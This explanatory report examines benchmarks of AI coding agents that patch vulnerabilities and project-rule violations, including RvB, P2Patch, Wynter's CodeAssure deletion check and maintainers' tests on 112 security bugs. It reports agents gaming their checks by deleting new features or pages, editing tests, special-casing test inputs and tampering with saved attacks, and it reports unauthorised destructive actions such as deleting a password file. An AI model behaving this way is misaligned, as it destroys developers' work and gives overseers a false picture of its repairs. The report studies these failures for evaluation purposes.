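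All these models are older than the ones in use in late 2026, so the percentages are not current failure rates. The newest, GPT-5.3-Codex, dates from February of that year. *CWE-bench* (2026), published in October, requires newer agents to find unlabelled vulnerabilities in real projects and patch them. A patch counts only if it blocks the attack and preserves the program's behaviour. The benchmark's developers have kept 150 tasks private so that they can test later models on unseen problems.

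## RvB: repair guided by repeated attacks and regression checks

RvB (Red Team vs. Blue Team) gives its repair agent a written report of each successful attack, which is much more detailed than the one-word service status the contest defenders could look up. Huang and colleagues, who published the system in January 2026, reported no service disruption with RvB, compared with a rate as high as 60% for a system of cooperating agents.

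### One round of the loop

Two agents take turns on a running web application. The attacker is CAI, from the same group as the contests above, and the defender is Mini-SWE-Agent, a coding agent that works through a command line. Both use Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash model.

1. The attacker probes the application for up to 30 turns. If it breaks in, it writes a report that names the vulnerable file, the faulty code, the cause and the input it used.
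2. The defender uses the report to edit the code. It then restarts the application's container (an isolated environment with everything the application needs to run) and checks both the service and the vulnerability, with up to three retries.
3. The patched application goes back to the attacker, and the next round begins.

The loop runs for at most five rounds. It ends sooner if neither agent produces anything new, if the repair step crashes, or if the number of vulnerabilities stays the same for three rounds. Neither agent remembers earlier rounds and nobody retrains the model, so only the application changes. If the defender fixes a vulnerability in round 1, the attacker can't exploit it in round 2 and has to look for another.

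Huang and colleagues describe this as a game in which the attacker holds beliefs about the defence and updates them by Bayes' theorem. They state that the attacker's uncertainty, measured as entropy *H*, never rises from one round to the next:

H(b<sub>k+1</sub>) ≤ H(b<sub>k</sub>)

Here b<sub>k</sub> is the attacker's probability distribution over possible defences at the start of round *k*. The inequality holds on average but not for every observation. For example, an attacker who is 90% sure that the shop uses a simple filter might drop to 50% after an unexpected error.

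The bigger problem for service disruption is that the model includes a payoff for the attacker but none for the clerk who needs to search for orders. Huang and colleagues call the loop zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. The defender could win such a game by shutting down the shop's website. Catching that failure would require a check from outside the game, such as a test of the service.

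### How the experiment measured disruption

In each round, Huang and colleagues check each vulnerability with an attack and a regression test of the service. Their disruption rate is the share of all cases in which the attack and the service test both fail. They count a defence as successful if the attack fails and the service test passes, so their "Defense Success Rate" is a repair rate. They also use a "Fake Defense Success Rate", which they describe as the share of attacks that fail only because the patch broke the service. But their formula counts every failed attack, including those stopped by a proper repair, so it gives the defect-gone rate.

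The service test fails if, for example, the application returns a server error or an interface is missing. Huang and colleagues don't list the pages or functions the test covers, or say whether the defender sees the same test during the repair. If it does, it could keep editing until that particular test passed.

A check that only restarts the container would miss most lost features. The test application uses PHP, which normally loads a page's code only when someone requests that page, so the server can start even if a page has been deleted. A test that requests the page would detect the deletion. But if the agent had put an early `return` in the shop's search function, that test could miss the fault, because the page might still load normally and list no orders.

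The paper's sample attack report concerns a page for removing orders. A test that such a page still works would have to remove an order and then check that it was gone. The paper doesn't show that the service test did this, so the 0% rate is better evidence against crashes and missing pages than against subtler losses of function.

### Results by round

The experiment used ten vulnerabilities in one application, Pharmacy Management System 1.0.

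| | Distinct successful attacks so far | Repair rate | Service disruption rate, of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| RvB, round 1 | 5 | 60% | 0% |
| RvB, round 2 | 5 | 60% | 0% |
| RvB, round 3 | 7 | 80% | 0% |
| RvB, round 4 | 7 | 80% | 0% |
| RvB, round 5 | 7 | 90% | 0% |
| Cooperating agents | 5 | 70% | up to 60% |

Each vulnerability accounts for 10 percentage points, so RvB finished with nine repairs and the baseline with seven. A difference of two repairs could easily be due to chance. However, the scoring favours the baseline, because its 70% combines successes from all its rounds, while each RvB figure covers a single round.

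The disruption result, six cases against none, is harder to attribute to chance, but it is still uncertain. All ten vulnerabilities are in the same application, so one bad edit to a shared file could have broken several cases. Huang and colleagues report no error bars or repeat runs. Even if the ten cases were independent, a system with a true disruption rate of 26% would show no disruption about one time in twenty.

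The baseline's two percentages, 70% and 60%, also can't describe the same round, because they add up to 130% and no case can be both repaired and disrupted at once. If both figures follow the published definitions, at least three of the vulnerabilities that the baseline repaired in some round were disrupted in another. The agents may have broken their own earlier repairs, or fixed a service they had broken before. Huang and colleagues plot the baseline's disruption but don't print the values for each round, so readers can't get an exact count of the features still broken at the end.

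RvB's 90% repair rate may include vulnerabilities that nobody repaired. A vulnerability counts as defended if the attack fails, so one that the attacker never managed to exploit would count too. By round 5, nine vulnerabilities counted as defended, but the attacker had found seven distinct successful attacks. The difference could also arise if one edit fixed two vulnerabilities or one attack worked on several pages.

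A stronger attacker might have produced a much lower score. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* includes 117 rounds in which a defending agent changed the source code, and the attacker won 115 of them. In one round, a test confirmed that the original attack no longer worked, but the attacker read the patch and found a way around it. RvB uses the same model for both sides, so the attacker may not try the attacks that the defender fails to anticipate.

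Researchers at the same laboratory later tried RvB with four models: GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Max, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that RvB consistently beat the cooperating agents. It repeats the disruption rates of 60% and 0% but doesn't break them down by model. AI45Lab's web summary, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, adds that the repair rate reached 90% or more by round 5 for "the stronger models". The repair rate evidently depended on the model, and the disruption rate may have too.

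### Why the agent needs both kinds of feedback

RvB gives the agent two kinds of feedback on its repairs. The agent learns from the attack report and the repeated attack whether the hole is closed, and from the service check whether the application still works. The shop's order search is an example of what can happen over two rounds when one kind of feedback is missing. The service check in this example is a search for Smith.

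| Feedback to the agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Shop at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only | Agent deletes the search page. The attack fails, so the repair passes. | The attacker finds no search page to attack. | No hole, but no order search |
| Service check only | Agent changes nothing. The search for Smith works, so the repair passes. | The same happens again. | Order search works, but the hole is open |
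| Both | Agent deletes the page, but the search for Smith fails. It restores the page and adds the exact-match guard, which passes. | A varied attack gets past the guard. Agent now sends the name to the database separately, which passes. | Order search works and the hole is closed |

An agent with only one kind of feedback could still write the correct fix, since a capable model may understand what the shop needs. But the feedback gives it no reason to prefer that fix to a deletion or an empty patch.

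Real agents also leave vulnerabilities open while passing function tests. On a scale from 0 to 1, the language-model patches in *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) averaged 0.832 for functionality but only 0.251 for security. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, 27.1% to 44.4% of failed repairs passed the regression tests but left the attack working. This failure was more common than stopping the attack but breaking something.

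A repair loop can use both kinds of feedback without an active attacker. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), a verifier runs the standard compile, replay and test checks after each edit and returns any failure output to the agent. The agent has up to 150 turns, and the run stops at the first patch that passes all the checks. Because the replayed input never changes, a patch that blocks only that input would pass. RvB's repeated attacks are meant to catch such patches.

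They are much less useful against over-broad patches. The letters-only filter would pass every check in the table's last row, and a third or fourth round of attacks wouldn't expose it. More rounds might even make matters worse, because each new attack gives the agent another reason to refuse input, while the list of legitimate searches doesn't grow. To catch the filter, the shop would have to add benign inputs such as Smith-Jones to its checks.

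### What reduced the disruption?

Huang and colleagues conclude from the execution logs that the attacker's precise reports kept the defender from making indiscriminate or destructive changes. This is plausible because an agent that knows which line is faulty has less reason to rewrite or delete whole files. The cooperating agents, by contrast, had to search for the vulnerabilities themselves.

The RvB paper describes the attacker as a strict verifier that ensures repairs don't compromise availability. A failed attack can't ensure this, because an attack fails on a deleted page just as it does on a repaired one. If the attacker reduced disruption, it must have done so mainly through the information it gave the defender before the edit.

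The experiment doesn't separate these explanations because Huang and colleagues report no *ablations*, which are runs with one component removed (the attack reports, the repeated rounds, the service check or the retries). A natural test would compare four versions of the same defender, with and without the reports and with and without the service check, to measure how much each contributed to the fall from 60% to 0%.

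BountyBench gives some reason to doubt that precise reports are enough. Its agents also received details of the vulnerability, but 8% to 41% of their apparent fixes broke an invariant. Those agents used older models and faced a documented set of function tests. A more lenient service test could account for part of RvB's better result.

### P2Patch: repeated attacks on 101 vulnerabilities

*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) tested a similar loop on 101 known vulnerabilities in Java, C and C++ projects, and did run ablations. An attacking agent receives a description of the flaw and must first produce a working attack. A patching agent blocks it, and the attacker then looks for a different attack on the same flaw, for up to four rounds. The final patch must block every attack that succeeded in earlier rounds.

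A separate program evaluates both agents' work by running the attacks and regression tests. It counts a failed test against the patch only if a comparison with the original code suggests that the patch caused the failure. It also undoes any change the patching agent makes to the saved attacks, because that agent could otherwise pass by deleting them. Changes the attacker makes to the product's code are undone too, so that it can't win by weakening the product.

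P2Patch also improves on RvB's scoring, which records each attack only as a success or a failure. P2Patch records an attack as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive, and the patching agent gets no credit for an inconclusive result. If a patch breaks the build or the attack times out, the result is inconclusive, so the agent isn't rewarded for a program that doesn't run. An attack on a deleted page that returns "page not found" would probably still count as blocked, so the regression tests would have to detect such deletions.

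In 41 of the 101 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 in both roles, the attacker got past a patch that had already blocked the original attack. A system that accepted the first patch to stop the known attack would have accepted all 41 of these patches. The share of runs where this happened ranged from 31% to 47% across four models, so the result wasn't limited to Haiku. Some of the new attacks may be close variants of old ones, since the program doesn't check how different they are.

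To measure the effect on the final patches, Iranmanesh and colleagues wrote more attacks by hand and hid them from the agents. The developers' official fix stops some of these attacks, but others still work after it, and those cover 40 of the vulnerabilities. The figures below are the average share of hidden attacks blocked, counting zero for any vulnerability the system failed to repair.

| What the patching agent had | Attacks the official fix stops | Attacks the official fix misses |
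|---|---|---|
| Description of the flaw | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| Description and a first working attack | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| Description, first attack and repeated attacks | 84.7% | 62.5% |

Only the gains from repeated attacks were statistically significant (p = 0.002 for the first column of results and 0.016 for the second). Most of the gain in the second column came from the earliest extra rounds. The first attack alone could make a repair worse. For one vulnerability, the agent repaired only the route that this attack used, whereas the agent given only a description repaired more routes. The attacker then found no new attack, so the loop never corrected the mistake.

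In P2Patch, repeated attacks cost $2.09 per vulnerability, compared with $0.45 for a single repair from the description. Huang and colleagues, however, found that RvB used 18% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) than its baseline of cooperating agents. The results differ largely because of the baselines. P2Patch's baseline made one pass at an already described flaw, while RvB's had to find the flaws and could continue for five rounds.

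These ablations show that repeated attacks improve security, but not what the service check contributes, because every version had the same regression tests. The evidence on disruption comes from a manual review of the patches that had passed all the automatic checks. Two reviewers, who didn't know which model had written each patch, looked for unintended changes in function, weakened security code, tampering with tests or the build, and new security risks.

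With Haiku, they rejected 1 of 99 patches. With GPT-5.6-luna, a model from OpenAI, they rejected 26 of 92, or 28%. Some of the 26 may have had faults other than lost features, so 28% isn't a service disruption rate. But all 26 had stopped the attacks and passed the regression tests, so the two kinds of feedback together can still let through many bad patches, and the number depends heavily on the model.

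## Planted rule violations: agents that delete the new feature, and a check that stops them

The RvB and P2Patch experiments did not show how much a check on the service reduces disruption. Wynter measured this in November 2026 for one simple check, which reports when an agent has deleted a newly added file. The defects were violations of project rules rather than security holes. Without the check, agents often removed the violations by deleting the new feature.

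The check is part of CodeAssure, a commercial code checker, and Wynter is affiliated with the company that develops it. To limit bias, the study team wrote the defects and scoring rules before running any agent, kept the checker out of the scoring, and published the outcome of every run. But the same team built the checker and the scorer, and nobody audited the repaired code blind. Outsiders can recompute the statistics, but they need a confidentiality agreement to see the agents' edits.

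### The defects and the agents

A *pull request* is a proposed set of changes that a project's maintainers review before accepting it. The study used 30 pull requests on copies of ten open-source projects in C++, Rust, Python, TypeScript and Java. Each pull request added a small feature in the project's own style. The team planted 31 defects in 25 of them and left the other 5 correct.

| Type of defect | Example | Pull requests |
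|---|---|---|
| Visible in the code | A renamed function that other code still calls by its old name | 3 |
| Broken convention | Service code that prints to the console | 8 |
| Broken architecture rule | A database module that imports a web page's code, or a new command without its required test | 9 |
| Several of these | Two or three defects in separate files | 5 |

Most of these defects are hard to spot without knowing the project's rules. Nine free code-analysis tools, run without project-specific rules, together detected 8 of the 31. CodeAssure detected all 31, at least in part, but its configuration already included the types of rule that the defects broke. The comparison therefore measures how much knowing the rules helps rather than how good the analysis is.

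The agent was Claude Code running one of three Anthropic models: Haiku 4.5 (small), Sonnet 5.5 (medium) or Fable 5.1 (large). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 as a version of the company's most capable model at the time. The agent could edit files and use a command line, but it had no compiler or other build tools, so it couldn't build the code or run tests. Nobody intervened during a run.

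Each model worked under three conditions:

- **Alone.** The agent reviewed the pull request against the project's conventions and structure. Its instructions were to fix any problems the pull request introduced and keep the change minimal.
- **Findings only.** The agent's task was to fix what the checker reported. Each finding gave the location of a violation and the goal of the repair, but no patch. If findings remained after the first attempt, the agent got one more.
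- **Findings and deletion check.** This was the same, except that the checker also reported a fault if a file added by the pull request had gone missing.

With five runs per pull request, each model made 125 attempts at the defective pull requests under each condition, and 25 at the correct ones.

### Repaired, removed or not repaired

Suppose a developer at the invented shop submits a pull request that adds a gift voucher page. The new file prints messages to the console, which the shop's rules forbid. Wynter's scorer would record one of three outcomes.

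- *Repaired*: the violation is gone, and every non-test file the pull request added still exists and contains code. For example, the agent sends the messages to a log file.
- *Feature removed*: the violation is gone, but at least one of those files is missing or contains no working code. The agent has deleted the voucher page.
- *Not repaired*: at least one planted defect remains, whatever else the agent did.

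These rules can overcount or undercount removals. If an agent moved the voucher code into an existing file and deleted the new file, the scorer would probably record a removal even though the page still worked. Like RvB's disruption rate, the count also omits any deletion by an agent that left another defect in place.

### Results for agents working alone

| Model | Repaired | Feature removed | Not repaired | Defect-gone rate | Repair rate | Removals, of apparent fixes |
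|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 35 | 13 | 77 | 38% | 28% | 27% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 59 | 31 | 35 | 72% | 47% | 34% |
| Fable 5.1 | 56 | 44 | 25 | 80% | 45% | 44% |

Fable cleared the defects in 100 of its 125 runs (80%), but it removed the feature in 44 of those, so only 56 runs (45%) counted as repairs. Sonnet cleared the defects in fewer runs, 90, but made more repairs, 59, because it removed the feature in only 31.

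Measuring only whether the defect was gone would therefore rank Fable eight points above Sonnet, but Sonnet's repair rate is two points higher than Fable's. Fable's apparent lead came from deletions. The two-point difference is only three runs, too few to show that Sonnet is the better repairer.

Agents deleted the new feature mostly in pull requests that violated architecture rules or had several defects, where the fault was usually in a new file. Fable deleted the feature in 24 of its 45 architecture-rule runs and fixed the violation in only 13. When the defect was visible in the code itself, the three models together fixed it in 44 of 45 runs.

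### Why deletion satisfies the instruction

The agent working alone was told to fix any problems the pull request introduced. Deleting the voucher page satisfies that instruction, because the pull request then introduces no problems, which is why Wynter counts the deletion as specification gaming. As with the order search, deletion also takes less understanding than a repair, since the agent only needs to know which file is at fault.

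New code is especially easy to delete because little else depends on it. The old test for Smith would fail if an agent deleted the shop's order search, but no existing test depends on the voucher page. Regression tests therefore wouldn't have caught many of these deletions, even if the agents could have run them. No customer has used the voucher page yet, so the immediate loss falls on the developer who wrote it.

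In ordinary repairs, models tend to delete too little. Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, compared five models' patches with the developers' own fixes on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues in Python projects. Even on tasks that all five models solved, the patches kept an average of 28% to 35% of the code that developers had deleted in each task. In 29% of passing patches, the model kept the old logic and added a condition to bypass it. Agents may work around established code but treat new code as disposable. This would explain both results, but neither study tested it.

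Coding agents also game tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests to contradict the written task and told agents to follow the task. An agent could pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognises a particular test input. GPT-5 passed 54% of the tasks in one version based on SWE-bench. When agents could see which tests had failed and resubmit, the average cheating rate across models rose from 33% to 38%. Letting the agent stop and ask for a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

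Clearer instructions might prevent some deletions too. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder, and recorded actions that the user hadn't authorised. Claude Code took no such actions when it was told explicitly what it was allowed to do, but it took them in 17.1% of the same scenarios when it wasn't told, sometimes deleting the only copy of a password file.

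A wrong instruction can also cause damage. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), the agent Codex CLI rewrote working code to match an outdated instruction file in 20 of 80 runs. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Adding one sentence eliminated these rewrites. Wynter didn't test the obvious equivalent, telling the agent to keep the new feature.

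### What the findings and the deletion check each contributed

The table below gives two repair rates. Wynter later found that some repairs did not compile and that others kept the feature's file but no longer had the feature in it. The build-checked rate excludes these repairs.

| Model and feedback | Feature removed, of 125 | Repair rate | Build-checked repair rate | Mean cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
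| Haiku, alone | 13 | 28% | 26% | $0.18 |
| Haiku, findings only | 19 | 71% | 54% | $0.37 |
| Haiku, findings and deletion check | 7 | 86% | 69% | $0.42 |
| Sonnet, alone | 31 | 47% | 46% | $0.06 |
| Sonnet, findings only | 29 | 74% | 70% | $0.14 |
| Sonnet, findings and deletion check | 2 | 94% | 90% | $0.17 |
| Fable, alone | 44 | 45% | 45% | $0.91 |
| Fable, findings only | 17 | 86% | 85% | $1.22 |
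| Fable, findings and deletion check | 0 | 100% | 93% | $1.73 |

The findings alone raised the repair rate by 26 to 43 percentage points. They also cut deletions by more than half for Fable, but deletions barely changed for Sonnet and rose for Haiku.

Haiku's removals increased because, working alone, it had missed most of the violations, and it had no reason to delete the feature when it didn't notice a violation. With findings, it cleared the defects in 108 runs instead of 48, so it had many more chances to choose deletion. As a share of apparent fixes, removals fell for all three models, from 27% to 18% for Haiku, 34% to 24% for Sonnet and 44% to 14% for Fable.

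These figures give some support to Huang and colleagues' view that precise reports kept RvB's defender from making destructive changes. But even with precise reports, 14% to 24% of apparent fixes removed the feature. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the reports, because agents with findings had different instructions and a possible second attempt.

Wynter tested the deletion check more cleanly, turning off only the check and keeping the agent, instructions, number of attempts and scorer the same. Removals with the check were 7, 2 and 0 for the small, medium and large models, compared with 19, 29 and 17 without it. The defect-gone rate hardly changed, so with the check on, agents repaired defects they would otherwise have deleted.

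In the shop, the agent would delete the voucher page on its first attempt and then learn that the file was missing. On its second attempt, it would restore the page and send the messages to a log. With the check, the number of runs with a second attempt rose from 19 to 46 for Sonnet and from 7 to 18 for Fable. The extra attempts raised the cost of each change by 13% to 42%, or 3 to 51 cents.

#### How certain is the improvement?

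Five runs on the same pull request aren't independent, because a hard pull request is hard in every run. Wynter therefore averaged the runs for each pull request and compared the 25 averages between conditions. If the deletion check had no effect, each pull request's difference would be equally likely to favour either condition. The test reverses the signs of the differences in every possible combination and counts how often the overall difference is at least as large as the observed one.

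| Model | Gain in repair rate from the deletion check | p | Gain in build-checked rate | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 14 points | 0.036 | 15 points | 0.023 |
| Sonnet | 21 points | 0.010 | 21 points | 0.010 |
| Fable | 14 points | 0.12 | 8 points | 0.25 |

Fable's improvement came from only a few pull requests, which limits what this test can detect. If four pull requests differ between the conditions, the p-value cannot be lower than 2 × (1/2)<sup>4</sup> = 0.125, even if all four favour the check. The result for Fable is therefore inconclusive, though the fall from 17 removals to none is hard to dismiss.

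The findings and the deletion check together had a much clearer effect. They raised the build-checked repair rate by 43 points for Haiku, 45 for Sonnet and 48 for Fable, compared with each model working alone (all p < 0.001). With this feedback, Sonnet repaired twice as many runs as Fable did alone, at about a fifth of the cost.

A system could also block deletions instead of reporting them afterwards. In an earlier study by Wynter with the same checker, deleting a file required a person's approval, and nobody was there to give it. Repair rates were 91% to 100%, although that study used different changes and ran each only once. Qu and colleagues likewise found less overstepping with OpenHands, an agent framework that asks before continuing, than with three more permissive frameworks (0.2% to 4.5%, against 5.4% to 27.7%). Blocking might make a second attempt unnecessary, but an agent would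 then need another way to make the occasional correct deletion.

### What the deletion check misses

The check and the scorer both look mainly for missing files, so a low removal count doesn't prove the features survived. After scoring the runs, Wynter tried to build the code from all 851 apparent repairs, including those from a comparison with GitHub Copilot, and inspected the edits. For one project, the team could only check that the headers and symbols existed. Of the 851 repairs, 75 failed: 50 didn't compile, 21 had removed the feature while keeping its file, and 4 had replaced working code with a stub, a placeholder that does nothing useful.

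All 21 in-place removals were in two Python pull requests. Each pull request added a *validator*, which checks incoming data, to a part of the program that describes data formats. The validator imported code from another layer, which the project's rules forbade. The agents kept the file but deleted the validator, so the forbidden import was no longer needed. After the same kind of repair, a voucher page might load normally but accept any code a customer typed.

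Eight of those 21 cases occurred with the deletion check on. The scorer had also recorded nine removals under that condition, so at least 17 of 375 runs lost the feature. That is a disruption rate of about 4.5%, almost double the 2.4% from the scorer alone.

In six of the nine recorded removals, the checker reported the missing file but the agent didn't restore it. The checker failed to report two others, for reasons the team was still investigating. In the remaining case, Haiku emptied the file instead of deleting it, and the check doesn't cover emptied files.

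The 50 repairs that didn't compile were all in Rust or C++. Agents called functions that didn't exist, for example, or broke Rust's thread-safety rules. Nine of Fable's repairs with the deletion check didn't compile, all in one project where the check had led the agent to rewrite the code instead of deleting it. Accepting a patch that doesn't compile could do more harm than losing one new feature, because it might stop the whole program from building. But such a patch is much easier to catch, since any automatic build would reject it.

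Wynter recommends sending compiler errors back to the agent and extending the deletion check to functions and validators. An agent with a compiler would probably have fixed many of the 50 failures itself. Neither change would catch rewritten functions that compile but do the wrong thing, and the study didn't run the projects' tests to look for them.

### An incomplete list of findings

The checker's findings made one result worse. A pull request had added a required input to a shared function but left four existing calls without it. The checker reported only one of the four. In four of five runs with the deletion check on, Haiku corrected that call and stopped. The checker reported nothing more, so the other three calls stayed broken.

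Working alone, Haiku repaired this defect in all five runs, but when given findings, it had treated them as a complete list. The larger models, Sonnet and Fable, repaired it every time, with or without findings. They gave the new input a default value so that the old calls still worked, a repair that didn't depend on the findings being complete.

CodeAssure's developers have since changed the checker to report all four calls. Pylint, one of the free tools, had detected all four from the start. A more general precaution would be to tell the agent to look for related problems beyond the findings, though that could encourage unnecessary edits.

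### Edits to correct pull requests

Such edits were already common among agents working alone. On the five pull requests with no defect, Haiku edited the code in 16 of 25 runs and Sonnet in all 25. Fable edited it in 20 and removed the feature in the other 5. Those five removals had no benefit, because there was nothing to fix.

The checker reported nothing on these pull requests, and all three models left the code unchanged every time they used it. The instructions may explain much of this difference. The agents working alone were told to look for problems, while those with the checker were told to fix what it reported.

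Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, tested how the wording of instructions affects agents. They gave agents 200 real bug reports for which the code already contained the correct fix, and the agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 mini correctly made no change under different instructions.

| Instruction | Code correctly left alone |
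|---|---|
| Edit the code to address this report | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 47.5% |
| The bug report only | 60.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, and make no changes if it is gone | 88.5% |

The agents sometimes changed the code even after recognising that the bug was gone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised this in roughly 80% of runs under both instructions to reproduce the bug. It left the code alone in 80.5% of cases when the instruction allowed it to make no changes, but in only 65.5% when the instruction didn't.

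However, permission to do nothing can make an agent more likely to leave faulty code unchanged. When Gloaguen and colleagues supplied code with an incorrect fix, GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left it alone in 93.6% of cases with that permission, up from 77.3% with only the bug report. An agent that trusts an empty list of findings runs a similar risk, because the checker may have missed something.

### Comparison with Copilot's review

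Wynter also tested whether a general AI review would work as well as the checker. GitHub Copilot reviewed 24 of the defective pull requests, and Haiku or Sonnet then had one session to act on its comments. Each model made 72 runs, three per pull request.

| Model | Repair rate, alone | With Copilot's review | With findings and deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 28% | 40% | 86% |
| Sonnet | 47% | 46% | 94% |

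Copilot's review made no significant difference to either model (p = 0.35 and 0.65). Sonnet removed features less often with the review, in 13% of runs compared with 25% without it, but it left defects in place more often, so the repair rate didn't improve. Haiku removed features more often with the review, in 18% of runs compared with 10%. On the correct pull requests, each model still edited the code in 12 of 15 runs.

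The comparison favours CodeAssure, which had each project's rules and allowed the agent a second attempt. Wynter tested Copilot without custom review instructions, though it could read the maintainers' own guides. The result is therefore weak evidence of how Copilot would perform for a team that had written such instructions.

### Do abler models take larger actions?

Wynter suggests that a more capable agent may be more likely to take large actions, such as removing code it judges to be at fault, but didn't test this. The suggestion fits the results from agents working alone, where removals rose with model size, even as a share of apparent fixes.

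When agents received findings and the deletion check was off, Fable removed the feature in 14% of its apparent fixes, less often than Haiku (18%) or Sonnet (24%). If greater capability made agents readier to delete, Fable should still have deleted the most. Without findings, Fable may often have recognised that a new file was wrong but not known what the project required instead, and the findings supplied that information. That explanation is also untested. The three models differ in generation as well as size, which makes any trend harder to interpret.

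Evidence from other experiments is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on impossible tests, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. In *SpecBench* (2026), stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, which suggests less gaming.

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, identified unnecessary code by undoing each part of a patch and rerunning the tests. Across 18 models, the share of unnecessary code was unrelated to success on SWE-bench Verified. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks, models that solved more tasks also tended to leave more unnecessary code (correlation 0.59, p = 0.01). However, adding unnecessary code is a different kind of large action from deleting code.

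Ebrahimi and colleagues' evidence is closer to Wynter's question. They gave models 200 tasks that consisted only of deleting specified code. GPT-4.1 left some of that code behind in 114 tasks, compared with 20 for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-5.6 Sol more often deleted all of the specified code and also made some other invalid edit, often by deleting too much. It did this in 32 tasks, compared with 14 for GPT-4.1. MiniMax-M3, however, improved on its predecessors in both respects.

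Wynter also concludes that model size didn't predict how well an agent reviewed its own change. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) offers some support, since Haiku 4.5 outperformed the larger Sonnet 4.6 at code review, partly by reporting more problems. In Wynter's own results, however, Sonnet working alone repaired far more than Haiku did, and only the step from Sonnet to Fable brought no improvement.

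The software around the model may matter more than the model's size. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped its instructions in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the agent framework. Wynter used only Claude Code, one of the permissive frameworks, so Fable might delete the new feature much less often in a framework that asks for permission first.

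## Regression tests and maintainers' tests on 112 real security bugs

Le and colleagues at Northwestern University ran the projects' own tests on the agents' patches, which Wynter did not do. In October 2026 they published results for 112 past security bugs in 84 open-source projects, with 62 bugs in Go, 25 in Rust and 25 in C or C++. For each bug they also had the *maintainers' tests*, which the project's developers had added with their fix. The agent never saw the maintainers' tests.

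### The four stages

The agent received the faulty code and a description of the bug, and submitted a patch. Le and colleagues then judged the patch in four stages.

1. **Build.** They compile the patched program.
2. **Crash replay.** They run the proof-of-concept input ten times, because some bugs cause a crash only occasionally. One crash is enough to fail the patch.
3. **Regression tests.** They run the tests that existed before the fix.
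4. **Maintainers' tests.** They add the new tests and run the whole suite again.

A patch counts as a full repair only if it passes all four stages. The researchers first ran each bug's official fix through the same stages and discarded the bug if the fix failed.

In the shop example, the search for Smith belongs to stage 3. A search for O'Brien would belong to stage 4 if the shop's developers had added it as a test with their own fix. The letters-only filter would pass the first three stages and fail the fourth.

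### Two patches for one PHP bug

PHP's `range()` function lists the values between two endpoints, each of which can be a number or text. The call `range(9.9, '0')` should count down from 9.9 to 0.9 in steps of one, but it crashed one version of PHP.

The function labels each argument's type with a number, such as 5 for a decimal and 6 for text. Two pieces of text add up to 12, so the code treated any total of 12 or more as two pieces of text:

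```
if (start_type + end_type < 2 * IS_STRING) {
    goto handle_numeric_inputs;
}
/* otherwise, read both arguments as text */
```

But 5 + 7 is also 12, and in this call the function labels `'0'` with a 7. PHP therefore tried to read the number 9.9 as text and crashed.

The maintainers replaced the addition with a separate check on each argument, so that a mixed call goes to the code for numbers. An AI repair system kept the addition and added a check just before PHP reads the text. With that patch, if either argument isn't text, the function stops with an error saying that the argument must be a string.

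Both patches stop the crash and pass the existing PHP tests, which number about 18,700 according to *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026). Only the maintainers' new test distinguishes them. It calls `range(9.9, '0')` and compares the result with the ten correct numbers. The maintainers' patch returns those numbers, while the AI system's patch returns an error.

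The AI system's patch rejects a legitimate call, but that call was already crashing. The new check runs only where PHP was about to read the arguments as text, so it probably turns crashes into errors without breaking any call that still worked. Like the letters-only filter's failure on O'Brien, this is an incomplete fix rather than a service disruption.

### Pass rates at each stage

Le and colleagues ran three Claude models on all 112 bugs, using the open-source agent OpenCode. They did not publish a separate pass rate for the build stage.

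| Model | Crash stopped | Regression tests passed | Maintainers' tests passed | Crash stopped, but maintainers' tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 bugs |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 bugs |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 bugs |

The high scores on regression tests are weak evidence of good repairs, because an agent that changed nothing would score 100%. Opus 4.7 stopped the crash for 101 bugs, but 33 of those patches (33%) failed the maintainers' tests. Only 6 of its 112 patches failed the regression tests, so at least 27 of the 33 passed every test that existed before the official fix.

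The share of apparent fixes that failed the maintainers' tests fell from 44% with Sonnet 4 to 33% with Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 is no longer Anthropic's newest model, so the current share may be lower.

### What the gap consists of

A patch can fail the maintainers' tests because it broke something that used to work, because it stopped the crash without making the program do the right thing, or because it is a valid fix that behaves differently from the official one. Le and colleagues don't sort the 33 failures, a third of Opus 4.7's apparent fixes, into these groups, so we can't tell how many disrupted a service.

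At most 6 of Opus 4.7's 112 patches (5%) broke an existing test. More patches could disrupt service in ways those tests don't cover.

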